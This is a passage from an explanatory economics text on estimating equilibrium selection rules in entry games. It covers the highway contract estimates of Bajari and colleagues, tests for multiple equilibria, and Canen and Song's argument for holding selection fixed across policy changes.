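Here x(g, w) lists the features of equilibrium g, and β contains a coefficient for each feature. Suppose the only feature is whether the equilibrium is mixed, and its coefficient is 1. In the entry game, the mixed equilibrium then has weight exp(1) = 2.72 and each pure equilibrium has weight 1, so the mixed equilibrium has probability 0.58 and each pure equilibrium has probability 0.21. A coefficient of zero would make all three equally likely.

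To test trial values of the parameters, the researcher draws the unobserved parts of the payoffs at random, computes every Nash equilibrium of the resulting game, weights the equilibria by the formula and averages over many draws to get predicted probabilities. The estimates are the parameter values whose predictions best match the data. Finding all the equilibria is the slow step and could take 20 minutes for a single game with five players and two actions each. Bajari and colleagues avoid repeating this step by drawing a set of payoff tables and solving each one once. When the trial values change, they only adjust how much each table counts in the average.

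### Separating payoffs from selection

In practice the researcher has to estimate the payoffs too. In the two-firm game, each firm has one average profit when alone and another when it shares the market, which makes four unknowns. The data supply only three independent frequencies, too few to determine the payoffs even if the researcher knew the selection rule.

One remedy is an exclusion restriction, which requires a variable that affects one firm's payoffs but not its rival's, such as the firm's distance from its own warehouse. Suppose each firm's distance takes one of five values. Each firm then has two average profits at each of its own distances, which makes 20 unknowns for both firms. The 25 combinations of distances, with three frequencies each, give 75 equations, which leaves 55 for learning about selection. The distances must influence the selection rule only through payoffs, and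 only through a few summaries of them, such as total profit in each equilibrium. Otherwise each new distance would add new selection probabilities to estimate. Bajari and colleagues prove that this approach gives enough equations, but not that the equations have only one solution.

Their other approach relies on markets with extreme characteristics. If firm 2 is so far away that it almost never enters, firm 1 will enter whenever it would make a profit alone, so the selection rule doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the unobserved part of profit has a standard normal distribution. If firm 1 enters 84% of these markets, its average monopoly profit must be one standard deviation above zero. The researcher can estimate firm 1's average profit under competition in the same way, using markets that firm 2 almost always enters. Both estimates can then be extended to ordinary markets by assuming that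 profit is a linear function of the recorded characteristics.

To learn about selection, the researcher then needs markets with several equilibria where the recorded characteristics make profits and losses so large that the unobserved part hardly matters. Payoffs in these markets are practically known, so the subtraction in the first example works. To apply the result to other markets, Bajari and colleagues assume that the selection rule depends only on payoffs and stays the same if every payoff is multiplied by the same positive number. Firms with monopoly profits of 400 and a cost of competition of 1,000 would then choose among equilibria just as firms with values of 0.4 and 1 do.

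That is a strong assumption, because firms may try harder to coordinate when more money is at stake. The *Supplement to "Identification and Estimation of a Discrete Game of Complete Information"* (2010) acknowledges that the assumption excludes a rule under which the efficient equilibrium becomes more likely as its absolute advantage grows. The assumption also excludes rules that depend separately on some recorded variables but not on others. Firms worried about antitrust investigators might prefer such a rule, because some variables are easier to communicate than others. The assumption would also exclude a custom that last year's entrant goes first, unless last year's entry affected profits.

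Kashaev and Salcedo do not need to assume a formula for the selection rule. Under their conditions, data on a game of complete information reveal the probability of each outcome at each payoff state, even though the researcher does not observe all of that state. If firms play only pure equilibria, those probabilities are the selection rule. Each firm must have its own variable, such as distance, that can take any value and affects behaviour only through payoffs. These variables must also shift the distribution of payoff states enough for the researcher to distinguish behaviour at one state from behaviour at another.

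For example, suppose contested markets have either high or low profits, and the researcher cannot tell which. From the estimated payoffs, the researcher knows that 80% of contested markets near the firms' warehouses have high profits, compared with 20% of distant ones. Firm 1 wins 62% of the near markets and 38% of the distant ones. If h and l are its shares of the high-profit and low-profit markets, then 0.8h + 0.2l = 0.62 and 0.2h + 0.8l = 0.38, which gives h = 0.7 and l = 0.3. If high profits were equally common in both places, the two equations would have the same left-hand side and the researcher could not solve for both shares.

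### Highway contracts in California

Bajari and colleagues estimated a selection rule from 414 highway paving contracts that California awarded in 1999 and 2000. For each contract, firms decided whether to prepare a bid, and the lowest qualified bidder won. Firms could not legally discuss their plans, so it was reasonable to treat their decisions as simultaneous. Solving a game with all 271 bidders was impossible, so the model covers the entry decisions of four of the largest firms and takes the other firms' decisions as given.

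The study first used the bids to estimate how much each firm could expect to earn from a contract against each possible set of rivals. It then estimated the cost of preparing a bid and four coefficients in the selection rule. Distance from the project served as the exclusion restriction. An extra 92 miles of distance (one standard deviation) raised a firm's bid by about 2.3% of the state's cost estimate, which is large for an industry with profit margins below 5%.

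| Feature of the equilibrium | Coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the firms' joint profit | 6.44 | 5.62 to 7.51 |
| Has the highest Nash product among pure equilibria | 4.41 | 2.97 to 6.48 |
| Is worse for the firms than another equilibrium (Pareto dominated) | −5.38 | −6.72 to −4.10 |
| Uses only pure strategies | −1.35 | −2.49 to 0.20 |

The Nash product is a measure related to risk dominance, and is high when players would lose a lot by deviating from the equilibrium. Joint profit had the largest effect. If two equilibria are otherwise alike, the one that maximises joint profit is more than 600 times (about exp(6.44)) as likely to be selected. Bajari and colleagues take this as a sign of tacit collusion, in which firms that meet repeatedly settle, without discussing it, on what is best for the group.

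The evidence on mixed strategies is much weaker. In the estimates, a pure equilibrium is about a quarter as likely to be selected as a similar mixed one, but the interval for the coefficient includes zero, so the data are consistent with no difference. The study's summary still lists mixed strategies among the features that make an equilibrium more likely to be selected.

The other coefficients may also be unreliable. Three of the four firms bid on fewer than 8% of the contracts, and one of them, M. C. M. Construction, bid on only six. In the model, a firm's absence could reflect either a high cost of bidding or the selection of an equilibrium in which it stays out. The estimated cost for Kiewit Pacific was about $162,000, or 5% of the average winning bid, whereas an industry source put such costs at about 1% of a bid. If the estimated costs are too high, the selection coefficients are probably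 wrong as well.

In the supplement's simulations, estimating a selection coefficient took more data than estimating payoffs. The true coefficient on mixed equilibria in a two-firm game was 1. With 100 markets, the average estimate was 0.14 and the standard deviation was 2.30, so a single study could easily have got the sign wrong. With 400 markets, the average was 0.73 and the standard deviation was 0.38. The payoff estimates were close to the truth on average even with 25 markets. Every observation is informative about payoffs, but only an empty market or one with both firms is clear evidence of a mixed equilibrium. The highway study estimated four selection coefficients from about 400 contracts.

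### Correlated actions as evidence of switching

When players have private information, researchers can look for selection in the correlation between the players' actions. Suppose a data set contains many markets with the same public information, and each firm has a private cost that is independent of its rival's. Within one equilibrium the firms' actions are independent, because neither firm knows anything about the other's cost. But if some markets play one equilibrium and the rest play another, the actions are correlated across the whole data set.

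Let the firms enter with probabilities p₁ and p₂ in one equilibrium and q₁ and q₂ in the other, and let L be the probability that the rule selects the equilibrium with p₁ and p₂. Then

P(both enter) = L·p₁p₂ + (1 − L)·q₁q₂

P(firm i enters) = L·pᵢ + (1 − L)·qᵢ

The covariance is the probability that both enter minus the product of the two firms' separate probabilities. Expanding that product leaves p₁p₂ with the coefficient L − L² and q₁q₂ with (1 − L) − (1 − L)². Both equal L(1 − L). The cross terms p₁q₂ and q₁p₂ each have the coefficient −L(1 − L). Therefore

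Covariance = L(1 − L)(p₁ − q₁)(p₂ − q₂).

Suppose two shops attract customers for each other. Each opens with probability 0.8 in one equilibrium and 0.2 in the other, and L = 0.5. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. Each shop opens in half of all markets, but both open in 34% of them, compared with 25% if their decisions were independent.

Competing firms' entry decisions have a negative covariance across markets with different equilibria. If firm 1 enters with probability 0.8 and firm 2 with 0.2 in one equilibrium, these probabilities are reversed in the other, and each equilibrium occurs in half the markets, the covariance is −0.09 and both firms enter in only 16% of markets. De Paula and Xun Tang published a test in 2012 that uses two facts, which they explain in *Testable Implications of Multiple Equilibria in Discrete Games with Correlated Types* (2020). Players' choices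 are uncorrelated if the data contain a single equilibrium. If there are several, the sign of the correlation shows whether one player's action makes the same action more or less attractive to the other.

*The Strategic Timing of Radio Commercials* (Sweeting, 2009) uses multiple equilibria to study whether radio stations want to play commercials at the same time. They might, because a listener who changes station to avoid commercials would only find more of them. But stations in a city may also have their breaks together because they all prefer the same part of the hour. That preference is a less convincing explanation when stations cluster at different times in similar cities.

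For example, suppose each station chooses the earlier of two slots with probability 0.8 in half the cities and 0.2 in the rest. The two slots are equally popular overall, but two stations in the same city choose the same slot 68% of the time, compared with 50% if every station chose each slot with probability 0.5. Sweeting concluded that stations want to play their commercials at the same time, though their coordination is "far from perfect".

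### Recovering the rule from a mixture

A covariance can show that players switch between equilibria without identifying the selection rule. With two players, two equilibria and binary actions, there are five unknowns (p₁, p₂, q₁, q₂ and L), but the data supply only three independent numbers, because the probabilities of the four possible outcomes add up to one.

In the shop example above, suppose the rule selects a high-entry equilibrium with probability 0.36 instead of 0.5, and each shop opens with probability 0.9 in that equilibrium and 0.275 in the other. Each shop still opens in half of all markets, and both still open in 34%. No amount of data on two shops could distinguish this case from the original one.

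With a third player, the data can distinguish the original case from the alternative. Three binary actions have eight possible outcomes and so supply seven independent probabilities, which matches the number of unknowns (two entry probabilities for each player, plus L). If a third shop behaves like the other two, all three open in 26.0% of markets in the original case and in 27.6% in the alternative.

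Statisticians call such data a finite mixture, because each observation comes from one of a limited number of distributions and the researcher does not see which. With three identical shops, the calculation is short. Let z be a shop's probability of opening in the equilibrium that a market plays. Averaged over markets, z is 0.5, z² is 0.34 and z³ is 0.26, the observed frequencies with which one given shop, two given shops and all three open. Call the sum of the two possible values of z s and their product t. Both values satisfy z² = sz − t, and therefore also z³ = sz² − tz. Taking averages gives

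0.34 = 0.5s − t

0.26 = 0.34s − 0.5t

The solution is s = 1 and t = 0.16, so the two values of z are 0.8 and 0.2. Since shops open half the time on average, L must be 0.5. The data do not show which equilibrium to call the first, but swapping the names makes no substantive difference.

The method requires players' entry probabilities to differ between the equilibria. If the third shop opened equally often in both, its decisions would carry no information about which equilibrium was being played. With three players and three equilibria, there are also too many unknowns to estimate. There are nine entry probabilities and two free selection probabilities, but the data provide only seven independent outcome frequencies. Even with as many equations as unknowns, the solution may not be unique.

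### Hidden differences between markets

The strongest objection to inferring selection from correlated actions is that something else may cause the correlation. Suppose half of all towns have a good road link that both shops know about but is missing from the data. If each shop opens with probability 0.8 in those towns and 0.2 elsewhere, the covariance is again 0.09, although each town has only one equilibrium. Adding a third shop doesn't help distinguish road links from equilibrium selection, because both produce the same mixture.

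Aguirregabiria and Mira address this problem in their 2019 study. They begin by treating selection as one more hidden difference between markets. According to de Paula and Tang, the procedure is as follows:

1. Use the finite mixture to recover the players' choice probabilities in each hidden group of markets.
2. Use an exclusion restriction to work out the payoffs that would make each group's choices an equilibrium.
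3. Compare the payoffs. Two groups with the same payoffs but different choices are playing different equilibria of the same game, and two groups with different payoffs differ in a hidden characteristic.

The exclusion restriction is essential. Suppose a shop opens if α + δr plus a private standard normal shock is positive, where r is the other shop's probability of opening. An opening probability of 0.8 requires α + δr = 0.84, and a probability of 0.2 requires −0.84. If the two groups of towns have the same payoffs, then α + 0.8δ = 0.84 and α + 0.2δ = −0.84, which gives α = −1.40 and δ = 2.81. But the same probabilities also arise if the shops have no effect on each other (δ = 0) and α is 0.84 in one group and −0.84 in the other.

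A variable that affects only shop 2's payoff can distinguish between these explanations. Suppose shop 2 is slightly farther from its warehouse in some high-entry towns, and opens there with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8. Shop 1's probability of opening then falls to about 0.76 if δ is 2.81, but stays at 0.8 if δ is zero. To make this comparison, the researcher has to match the high-entry group at one distance with the high-entry group at the other.

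The selection rule follows from the sizes of the groups. Suppose 30% of towns have high entry, 20% have low entry with the same payoffs, and 50% have different payoffs. Then, for the payoffs shared by the first two groups, the rule selects high entry with probability 0.6 and low entry with probability 0.4. With α = −1.40 and δ = 2.81 there is a third equilibrium, in which each shop opens with probability 0.5. It occurs in none of the towns, so its estimated selection probability is zero.

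De Paula and Tang note that this method assumes a lot. The researcher must know the distribution of the private shocks, and the shocks must be independent of everything else, recorded or hidden. The hidden characteristic must take a limited number of values, and the choice probabilities must differ enough between groups to make the mixture solvable.

The assumption of private information matters. If the shops know each other's costs, correlated costs can produce correlated entry without any switching between equilibria. Using data on the entry and exit of grocery stores, Grieco (2013) found that overly restrictive assumptions about what players know can produce qualitatively misleading counterfactual predictions. Bajari and colleagues note that the number of equilibria grows on average as players join a game of complete information, but shrank in numerical work on a coordination game with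 private information. The choice between complete and private information therefore affects how much selection there is to estimate.

### Testing for a single equilibrium

Some researchers want only to know whether their data contain more than one equilibrium, because many estimators assume there is only one. If that assumption fails, the choice probabilities averaged across markets generally do not satisfy the conditions for any equilibrium, and the payoff estimates can be wrong.

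De Paula and Tang's 2012 test assumes that players' private information is independent, so a hidden road link could make it give a false result. Their 2020 test compares players in different markets. Suppose towns come in neighbouring pairs that tend to play the same equilibrium, and the researcher compares shop 1 in one town with shop 2 in the other. The test allows private information to be correlated between shops in the same town, but requires it to be independent across the two towns. The two shops' decisions are then uncorrelated if there is only one equilibrium, but the towns' shared selection makes them correlated if there are several.

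In one of de Paula and Tang's designs, a two-player game in which each player's action discourages the other, the calculated covariance was −0.030 when one market in ten played one equilibrium and the rest played the other, and −0.084 when markets split evenly. These figures are roughly proportional to L(1 − L), which is 0.09 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so a rarely played equilibrium is hard to detect.

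The assumption about neighbours may be hard to defend. De Paula and Tang suggest pairing married couples from similar regions when studying joint retirement, because local norms may influence which equilibrium couples play. But if couples in the same region have similar unrecorded health problems or pensions, their decisions could be correlated for reasons unrelated to selection.

In dynamic games, researchers can follow each market over time. In 2016, Taisuke Otsu, Martin Pesendorfer and Yuya Takahashi published tests of whether markets in the same state behave in the same way. Their method relies on an approximation that is accurate when there are many time periods, but many data sets have ten or fewer. *Testing homogeneity in dynamic discrete games in finite samples* (Bugni, Bunting and Ura, 2020) develops a test that works with any number of markets and periods. The test reshuffles the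 states and actions in ways that would leave the data equally likely if every market followed the same process in every period. For example, two markets can exchange actions if both started in the same state and moved to the same next state. The test rejects the hypothesis of a common process if the real markets differ from one another more than almost all the reshuffled ones do.

The two tests give different results for the American cement industry. The data come from an earlier study by Ryan and cover 23 markets over nine or ten periods. The 2016 test found evidence that the markets behaved differently from one another, but the test by Bugni and colleagues found none. In simulations with small samples, their test compared favourably with the 2016 test, both in avoiding false rejections and in detecting real differences. The 2016 result is therefore weak evidence of multiple equilibria in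 this industry.

Even a rejection would not identify the cause. Bugni and colleagues list three possible causes: a change in the industry during the period, permanent differences between markets that the researcher cannot see, and different equilibria. De Paula and Tang propose a way to separate hidden differences from equilibria in dynamic games. They assume that a market stays in one equilibrium while its hidden characteristic can change from period to period. A longer history therefore allows more combinations of hidden characteristics but no more equilibria, so the researcher can count the equilibria by comparing histories of different lengths.

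A test may fail to reject the hypothesis that players in every market choose the same equilibrium only because 23 markets are too few to reveal a difference. If players in every market do choose the same equilibrium, the estimated rule gives it a probability of one, and the data contain no examples of the conditions under which they would choose another.

### Payoff states outside the data

All of these methods estimate the selection rule only for payoff states and public information that occur in the data. If a subsidy moves some markets to (0.4, 0.4) and others are already there, the researcher can estimate the rule from the markets already there, perhaps finding the probabilities 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 from the first example. It is a further assumption that the subsidised markets would follow the same rule.

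If no market in the data is at (0.4, 0.4), a logit rule still gives selection probabilities for that state, but they depend on the rule's formula and not on observed choices. A policy that paid highway contractors to prepare bids would create the same problem. M. C. M. Construction, which bid on six of the 414 contracts, might then consider bidding on hundreds, and its rivals' past decisions contain almost no evidence of how they would coordinate with it.

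## The case for holding the selection rule fixed across policies

A selection rule estimated from past play helps predict the effects of a new policy only if the rule still applies under that policy. Canen and Song give a general argument for assuming that it does. Their invariance condition requires the selection probabilities at a payoff state to stay the same whenever the policy leaves the equilibrium actions at that state unchanged.

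A game's players, actions, payoffs and information determine the set of equilibrium actions at each payoff state, but not which equilibrium is played. Suppose either firm could be the sole entrant at (0.4, 0.4) both before and after a policy, yet firm 1's share of such markets rises from 50% to 80%. The game at that state is the same as before, so the cause of the rise must lie outside it, perhaps in a new trade association or a change of custom. A researcher who expects the selection rule to change should be able to name the cause.

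This puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects selection to change, but it doesn't show that selection will stay the same. Something other than payoffs already decides between the two equilibria before the policy, and nothing in the game implies that its influence will be constant. Invariance resembles the assumption behind most forecasts. For example, labour economists often predict how a higher minimum wage would affect inequality by extrapolating the existing relationship between the two, an approach known as decomposition, and so assume that the relationship will last.

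### Canen and Song's theorem

Extrapolation is harder to justify in a game, because a policy may give players a reason to abandon their old strategies. Canen and Song prove that it is nevertheless valid under certain conditions. They divide the payoff state into a public part, which every player sees, and a private part for each player. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The policy changes only the public part. For example, it might introduce a tax break that both firms can see, while each firm's private costs stay the same.
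2. Players' beliefs about each other's private parts do not change. This requires that a firm that knows its own costs can infer nothing more about its rival's costs from the size of the tax break.
3. The equilibrium actions at each payoff state therefore stay the same. Compare a market that receives a tax break under the policy with an otherwise identical market that already had one. The firms in both face the same payoffs and hold the same beliefs, so the same strategies are best responses.
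4. By the invariance condition, the selection probabilities at that state stay the same too. The reduced form P(y | w) is then unchanged at every payoff state that can occur both before and after the policy.

The third step needs a proof because an equilibrium of the whole game is a plan for every payoff state, including states that only one of the two situations can produce. The proof works because all players see the public part, so each player can decide separately at each public value whether to deviate. Combining an equilibrium plan from the old game at the public values that the two situations share with an equilibrium plan from the new game at the other values therefore gives an equilibrium of the new game.

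The third step also shows how strong the invariance condition is. The condition applies only at states where the equilibrium actions are unchanged, but under the policies that the theorem covers, this includes every state shared by the old and new situations. The condition therefore requires the whole selection rule to stay the same at all shared states.

If the game has only one equilibrium, as some auctions do, the fourth step is automatic. Suppose a seller wants to know what revenue to expect from a reserve price (the lowest price at which the item will be sold) of 50. The seller can look at the winning bids in comparable auctions that already had that reserve price, without estimating how much the bidders value the item.

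### A prediction from observed behaviour

Researchers usually observe only part of the payoff state. Let x be the observed part, and suppose it is public and independent of the unobserved part. Let m(x) be the average outcome in markets with characteristics x, such as the share of those markets that firm 1 enters. If the policy changes x to f(x), the predicted average outcome is the average of m(f(x)) across markets. Researchers can calculate this without estimating payoffs, equilibria or selection probabilities.

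Suppose towns already offer firm 1 tax breaks of different sizes, and a policy would raise each by 0.1, up to a maximum of 0.2.

| Tax break now | Share of towns | Firm 1's entry rate now | Tax break under the policy | Predicted entry rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0.1 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 50% | 0.2 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 65% | 0.2 | 65% |

Firm 1 now enters 48% of towns. Under the policy, its predicted entry rate is 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 65% + 0.2 × 65% = 57.5%.

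If selection stays as it was, the same method can replace the earlier range of 33% to 50% for the share of markets in which firm 1 is alone after a subsidy of 0.2 with a single figure, 45%. Pair A, where a fair coin decides contested markets, gives 40% + 5%, and pair B, where firm 1 wins them all, gives 33% + 12%. Two sets of payoffs that fit the same data can give different predictions, and these two differ slightly on how many markets would be empty. But if some comparable markets already have the subsidy, the researcher can take all the frequencies from them without deciding between the pairs.

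The towns must be comparable. If towns offer tax breaks because few firms want to open there, the entry rate in towns with large tax breaks understates what the policy would achieve elsewhere. Canen and Song allow for this if recorded characteristics, such as local income, explain the link between tax breaks and firms' low interest. The researcher then compares only towns that share those characteristics.

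### Payoff states outside the support

Now suppose the policy has no maximum, so that towns with a tax break of 0.2 move to 0.3. No town in the data has a tax break that large, so firm 1's entry rate there could be anything from 0% to 100%. The other towns contribute 0.5 × 50% + 0.3 × 65% = 44.5%. The prediction is therefore a range from 44.5% to 64.5%, which is 20 percentage points wide because 20% of towns leave the support.

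For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the general result is

A ≤ predicted average ≤ A + Δ,

where A is the contribution of markets that stay within the support and Δ is the share of markets that leave it. Canen and Song show that the data cannot narrow this range. For each end of it, they construct a game that produces the same data before the policy and reaches that end afterwards. The two games differ only in their payoffs outside the support.

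An assumption about behaviour outside the support can narrow the range. For example, if a larger tax break never makes firm 1 less likely to enter, its entry rate at 0.3 is at least 65%, and the lower end of the range rises to 57.5%. Invariance alone cannot narrow the range this way, because it only transfers selection probabilities between situations in which the same payoff state occurs.

### Policies that the theorem does not cover

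The theorem does not generally apply to a policy that changes who is playing or what they can do. A merger removes a player, and the past behaviour of three firms doesn't show how the remaining two would share the market. Canen and Song also mention Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin's study of women's choices about work, children and welfare, in which one hypothetical policy abolishes a welfare programme. The data show how often women joined the programme, but not what they would do if they couldn't. Replacing an auction with a different way of selling raises the same problem.

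A policy that changes private information is also excluded, even if there is only one equilibrium. Suppose two firms each have a privately known monopoly profit drawn from a standard normal distribution, and each loses 1 if the other also enters. In equilibrium, a firm enters if its monopoly profit is above 0.36, which happens with probability 0.36. The cut-off equals the expected loss from competition, because the rival also enters with probability 0.36. Now suppose a policy adds 0.5 to both private profits. If the firms kept the old cut-off, each would enter with probability 0.56. But more frequent entry by a rival raises the expected loss from competition, so the cut-off rises to 0.5 and each firm enters with probability 0.50. Extrapolating from the old cut-off overstates entry because it ignores the change in the firms' beliefs about each other.

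Beliefs cause similar difficulties in dynamic games, where a policy today can change what players expect in later periods. Canen and Song leave those games to future work. Their theorem also excludes a policy that sets a continuously varying characteristic, such as a tax rate, to a single value in every market, such as 7%, because essentially no markets in the data have exactly that value.

### Three meanings of "the same selection"

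Researchers who say that selection stays the same may mean any of three things. Suppose d = 1, monopoly profits would be 0.4 for firm 1 and 0.5 for firm 2, and firm 2 is the sole entrant. A subsidy of 0.2 then raises firm 1's monopoly profit to 0.6, but either firm could still be the sole entrant.

**The firms play the same equilibrium.** Firm 2 was the entrant before the subsidy, so it remains the entrant. This assumption requires knowing one market's history, but not how firms in other markets select an equilibrium.

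The policy moves the market to a different payoff state, where the same selection function may assign different probabilities. If the rule is "the more profitable firm enters", it selects firm 2 at (0.4, 0.5) and firm 1 at (0.6, 0.5), so the entrant changes under an unchanged rule. Canen and Song's invariance condition compares selection at the same payoff state before and after the policy, not in the same market. A subsidised firm can therefore become more likely to enter contested markets, as Kashaev and Salcedo suggested, without violating invariance.

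**Selection depends on the state only through payoffs.** Canen and Song attribute this version to Aguirregabiria and Mira. Two situations with the same payoffs must have the same selection probabilities, whatever produced those payoffs. For example, a monopoly profit of 0.6 that includes a subsidy of 0.2 must have the same effect on selection as an unsubsidised profit of 0.6.

The last two assumptions are equivalent if the payoff state is just a list of the firms' profits. They can differ if it also includes where the profits come from. Consider the rule "a subsidised firm enters, and if neither firm has a subsidy, the more profitable one does". If firm 1's profit is 0.6 and firm 2's is 0.7, firm 1 enters if its profit includes a subsidy, and otherwise firm 2 enters. This rule can be a stable function of the payoff state even though it depends on more than payoffs.

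If selection depends only on payoffs, a researcher can use data from unsubsidised markets to predict how firms would choose under a subsidy that nobody has tried. If selection may also depend on the subsidy itself, the researcher needs data from subsidised markets. The logit rule of Bajari and colleagues depends only on payoffs, so a researcher can apply it to an untried policy.

In games with private information, the meaning of "the same equilibrium" is less obvious, because the players' choice probabilities change whenever payoffs do. Aguirregabiria and Mira solve this by grouping equilibria into types. Two equilibria of games with different payoffs are of the same type if a continuous path of equilibria connects them as one set of payoffs gradually changes into the other.

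Their classroom example has three types of equilibrium, with low, middle and high effort. The low type exists when the index of the teacher's effort is above 0.476, the high type when it is below 0.613, and the middle type only between those values. Suppose that classes with an index of 0.50 play the high type and classes with an index of 0.55 play the low type. Each index then has a single equilibrium in the data. If a training programme raises a teacher's index from 0.50 to 0.55, the prediction is high effort if the class keeps the same type of equilibrium, but low effort if the function from index to type stays the same.

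### Selection that does not jump

A researcher may prefer to assume less than a fixed rule for all payoff states. Aguirregabiria (2009), in *A Method for Implementing Counterfactual Experiments in Models with Multiple Equilibria*, lets the rule remain unknown and assumes only that the selected equilibrium changes smoothly with the model's parameters, without jumping from one type to another.

Let P be the list of players' equilibrium choice probabilities and t the parameters that a policy changes. An equilibrium satisfies P = F(t, P), where F gives the players' best responses when they expect the others to behave according to P. Suppose the data reveal the equilibrium P₀ at the current parameters t₀. If the selected equilibrium is a smooth function P(t), then P(t) = F(t, P(t)) at every nearby t. Differentiating both sides gives

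P′ = Fₜ + F_P · P′,

where Fₜ and F_P are the derivatives of F with respect to t and P. Collecting the terms in P′ gives

P′ = (I − F_P)⁻¹ Fₜ,

where I is the identity matrix. The approximate equilibrium at the new parameters t* is then

P(t*) ≈ P₀ + (I − F_P)⁻¹ Fₜ · (t* − t₀).

The researcher knows every term on the right after estimating the model and choosing the policy. If I − F_P is invertible, the implicit function theorem guarantees that exactly one smooth path of equilibria passes through P₀. The researcher can therefore use continuity to identify the new equilibrium without specifying why players chose the old one.

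In the earlier game with two shops, the equilibria solve P = Φ(α + δP), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, α = −1.40 and δ = 2.81. Suppose the data come from the high equilibrium, P = 0.8, and a policy changes α. At this equilibrium Fₜ is about 0.28 and F_P about 0.785, so P′ = 0.28/0.215, or about 1.3. Each increase of 0.01 in α should therefore raise the probability of opening by about 0.013.

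| Change in α | Linear approximation | Exact equilibrium of the same type |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| +0.02 | 0.826 | 0.822 |
| −0.02 | 0.774 | 0.767 |
| −0.05 | 0.73 | none (the only equilibrium is 0.15) |

The approximation is good for changes of 0.02 and poor for a change of 0.10. Aguirregabiria proposes improving it by iteration: put the approximate answer into F, put the result into F again, and so on. For the increase of 0.10, this gives 0.93, 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and eventually the exact equilibrium, 0.876. Iteration works only if the approximation is close enough to the equilibrium and the equilibrium is stable, meaning that best responses lead back to it from nearby.

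The last row of the table shows a failure that iteration cannot repair. The high equilibrium disappears when α has fallen by about 0.04. At that point F_P reaches one, so I − F_P is zero and the formula would require division by zero. But the researcher evaluates the derivatives at the old equilibrium, where they look normal, so the formula still returns 0.73. The continuity assumption has failed because no equilibrium of the old type remains. Aguirregabiria acknowledges that the method assumes this does not happen between the old and new parameters.

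Computing all the new equilibria and choosing the one closest to the old can violate continuity. Suppose a policy makes the shops depend much more on each other, so that α = −3.83 and δ = 6. The high equilibrium moves gradually from 0.8 to 0.98, and the middle one moves from 0.5 to 0.75. The new equilibrium closest to 0.8 is 0.75, but choosing it would mean that the shops had switched from the high equilibrium to the middle one.

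Continuity requires less knowledge of the rule than invariance does, but some rules satisfy invariance and violate continuity. The rule "the more profitable firm enters" can stay fixed across a policy change, yet the entrant changes abruptly when one firm's profit overtakes the other's. Aguirregabiria's method also assumes that the data come from a single equilibrium, so it does not cover firms that choose between equilibria by tossing a coin.

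### How applied work adopts the assumption

Many studies assume some form of invariance without describing it as a claim about behaviour. Jia (2008), in *What Happens When Wal-Mart Comes to Town*, modelled how Kmart and Wal-Mart chose store locations across more than 2,000 American markets. Stores of the same chain in neighbouring markets can share costs, so each chain has to choose all its locations together, and it has more than 10⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations. Listing every equilibrium is out of the question, but the one most profitable for Kmart can be found as follows:

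1. Suppose Wal-Mart has no stores, and find Kmart's most profitable set of locations.
2. Find Wal-Mart's best response to those stores.
3. Find Kmart's best response to Wal-Mart's new stores, and continue in turn until neither chain wants to change.

At each round Wal-Mart keeps its stores and may add more, while Kmart keeps or closes stores but never adds any, so the process must stop. It stops at an equilibrium where every store Wal-Mart has is one it also has in all the other equilibria, so Kmart prefers this equilibrium. Starting instead with no Kmart stores gives the best equilibrium for Wal-Mart. The method doesn't extend to three or more chains.

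Jia estimated the model at Kmart's best equilibrium and repeated the estimation at two others as a check. This check can show whether the estimates depend on the equilibrium assumed, but not whether the chains would keep choosing in the same way after a change. Jia then predicted the effects of a 10% increase in market size. As Canen and Song point out, this calculation relied on the same selection rule before and after the increase. The equilibrium selected is always the best one for Kmart, though the stores in it can change.

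Canen and Song find the same assumption in studies that always select an equilibrium better for all players, and in studies that estimate a formula for selection and reuse it, as Bajari and colleagues do. A highway study that reused its estimated coefficients would assume that contractors favoured joint profit as strongly as before, even if the policy changed how much they could gain from doing so. In 2009 Aguirregabiria observed that most empirical studies of dynamic competition between firms either made no counterfactual predictions or ignored the possibility of several equilibria when making them.

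Invariance means that the selection rule is the same before and after a policy, so testing it requires data from both periods. Canen and Song use such data to compare their predictions with airlines' actual entry decisions after a change in the law.

### The objection that invariance is a convenience

Holding the selection rule fixed is convenient because it replaces a range with a single number and a difficult computation with an average. That convenience is a reason to be suspicious of the assumption. Aguirregabiria makes a related point about rules that select the best equilibrium for everyone or for one player. Researchers who believed such a rule would also use it when estimating payoffs, because it would make the estimates more precise.

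One argument for holding the selection rule fixed is that the alternatives also require strong assumptions. A researcher who leaves selection unrestricted usually has to specify how payoffs depend on market characteristics and how the unobserved parts of payoffs are distributed. A researcher who assumes the rule is fixed can use an average of observed behaviour instead, without specifying either. This assumption might reasonably appeal to a researcher who has good data on comparable markets but little confidence in any model of profits.

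Canen and Song concede that the condition is "not innocuous" and consider it most reasonable for small policy changes. They argue that a small change leaves the players in nearly the same environment, and they note that many published predictions concern such changes. They cite Jia's 10% increase in market size and a study by Magnolfi and Roncoroni of a change that affected only 13% of markets.

If a policy affects 13% of markets and selection changes only there, the error in a firm's predicted overall entry rate cannot exceed 13 percentage points, however large the change is in each market. A policy that makes a 10% change in every market has no such limit, and the possible error depends on how many markets are contested. With the payoffs of pair A, 10% of markets are contested after the subsidy, so a switch from a fair coin to "always firm 1" would raise the share of markets in which firm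 1 is alone from 45% to 50%. If 40% of markets were contested, the same switch would add 20 points.

The size of a policy therefore limits the error only if selection responds in proportion to payoffs. That is plausible when firms follow a custom they wouldn't question for a slightly higher profit. It is less plausible when the policy draws attention to one firm, because even a very small subsidy that both firms know about could determine which of them enters.

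## The case for deriving selection from a theory of coordination

A researcher with a theory of how players coordinate can calculate the payoffs under a new policy and use the theory to predict which equilibrium players will choose, instead of carrying over a selection rule from past data. This would be most useful for a policy that moves markets into conditions not seen in those data. Lee and Pakes (2009), in *Multiple Equilibria and Selection by Learning in an Applied Setting*, also point out that a change in costs or payoffs may alter how players choose, so a theory may be needed even if past data reveal which equilibrium they chose.

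Many of these theories make selection depend only on payoffs, which is enough to satisfy Canen and Song's invariance condition.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Suppose two players each decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets 4 if the other also invests and 0 if not. A player who stays out gets 3 either way. Both investing is an equilibrium, and so is both staying out.

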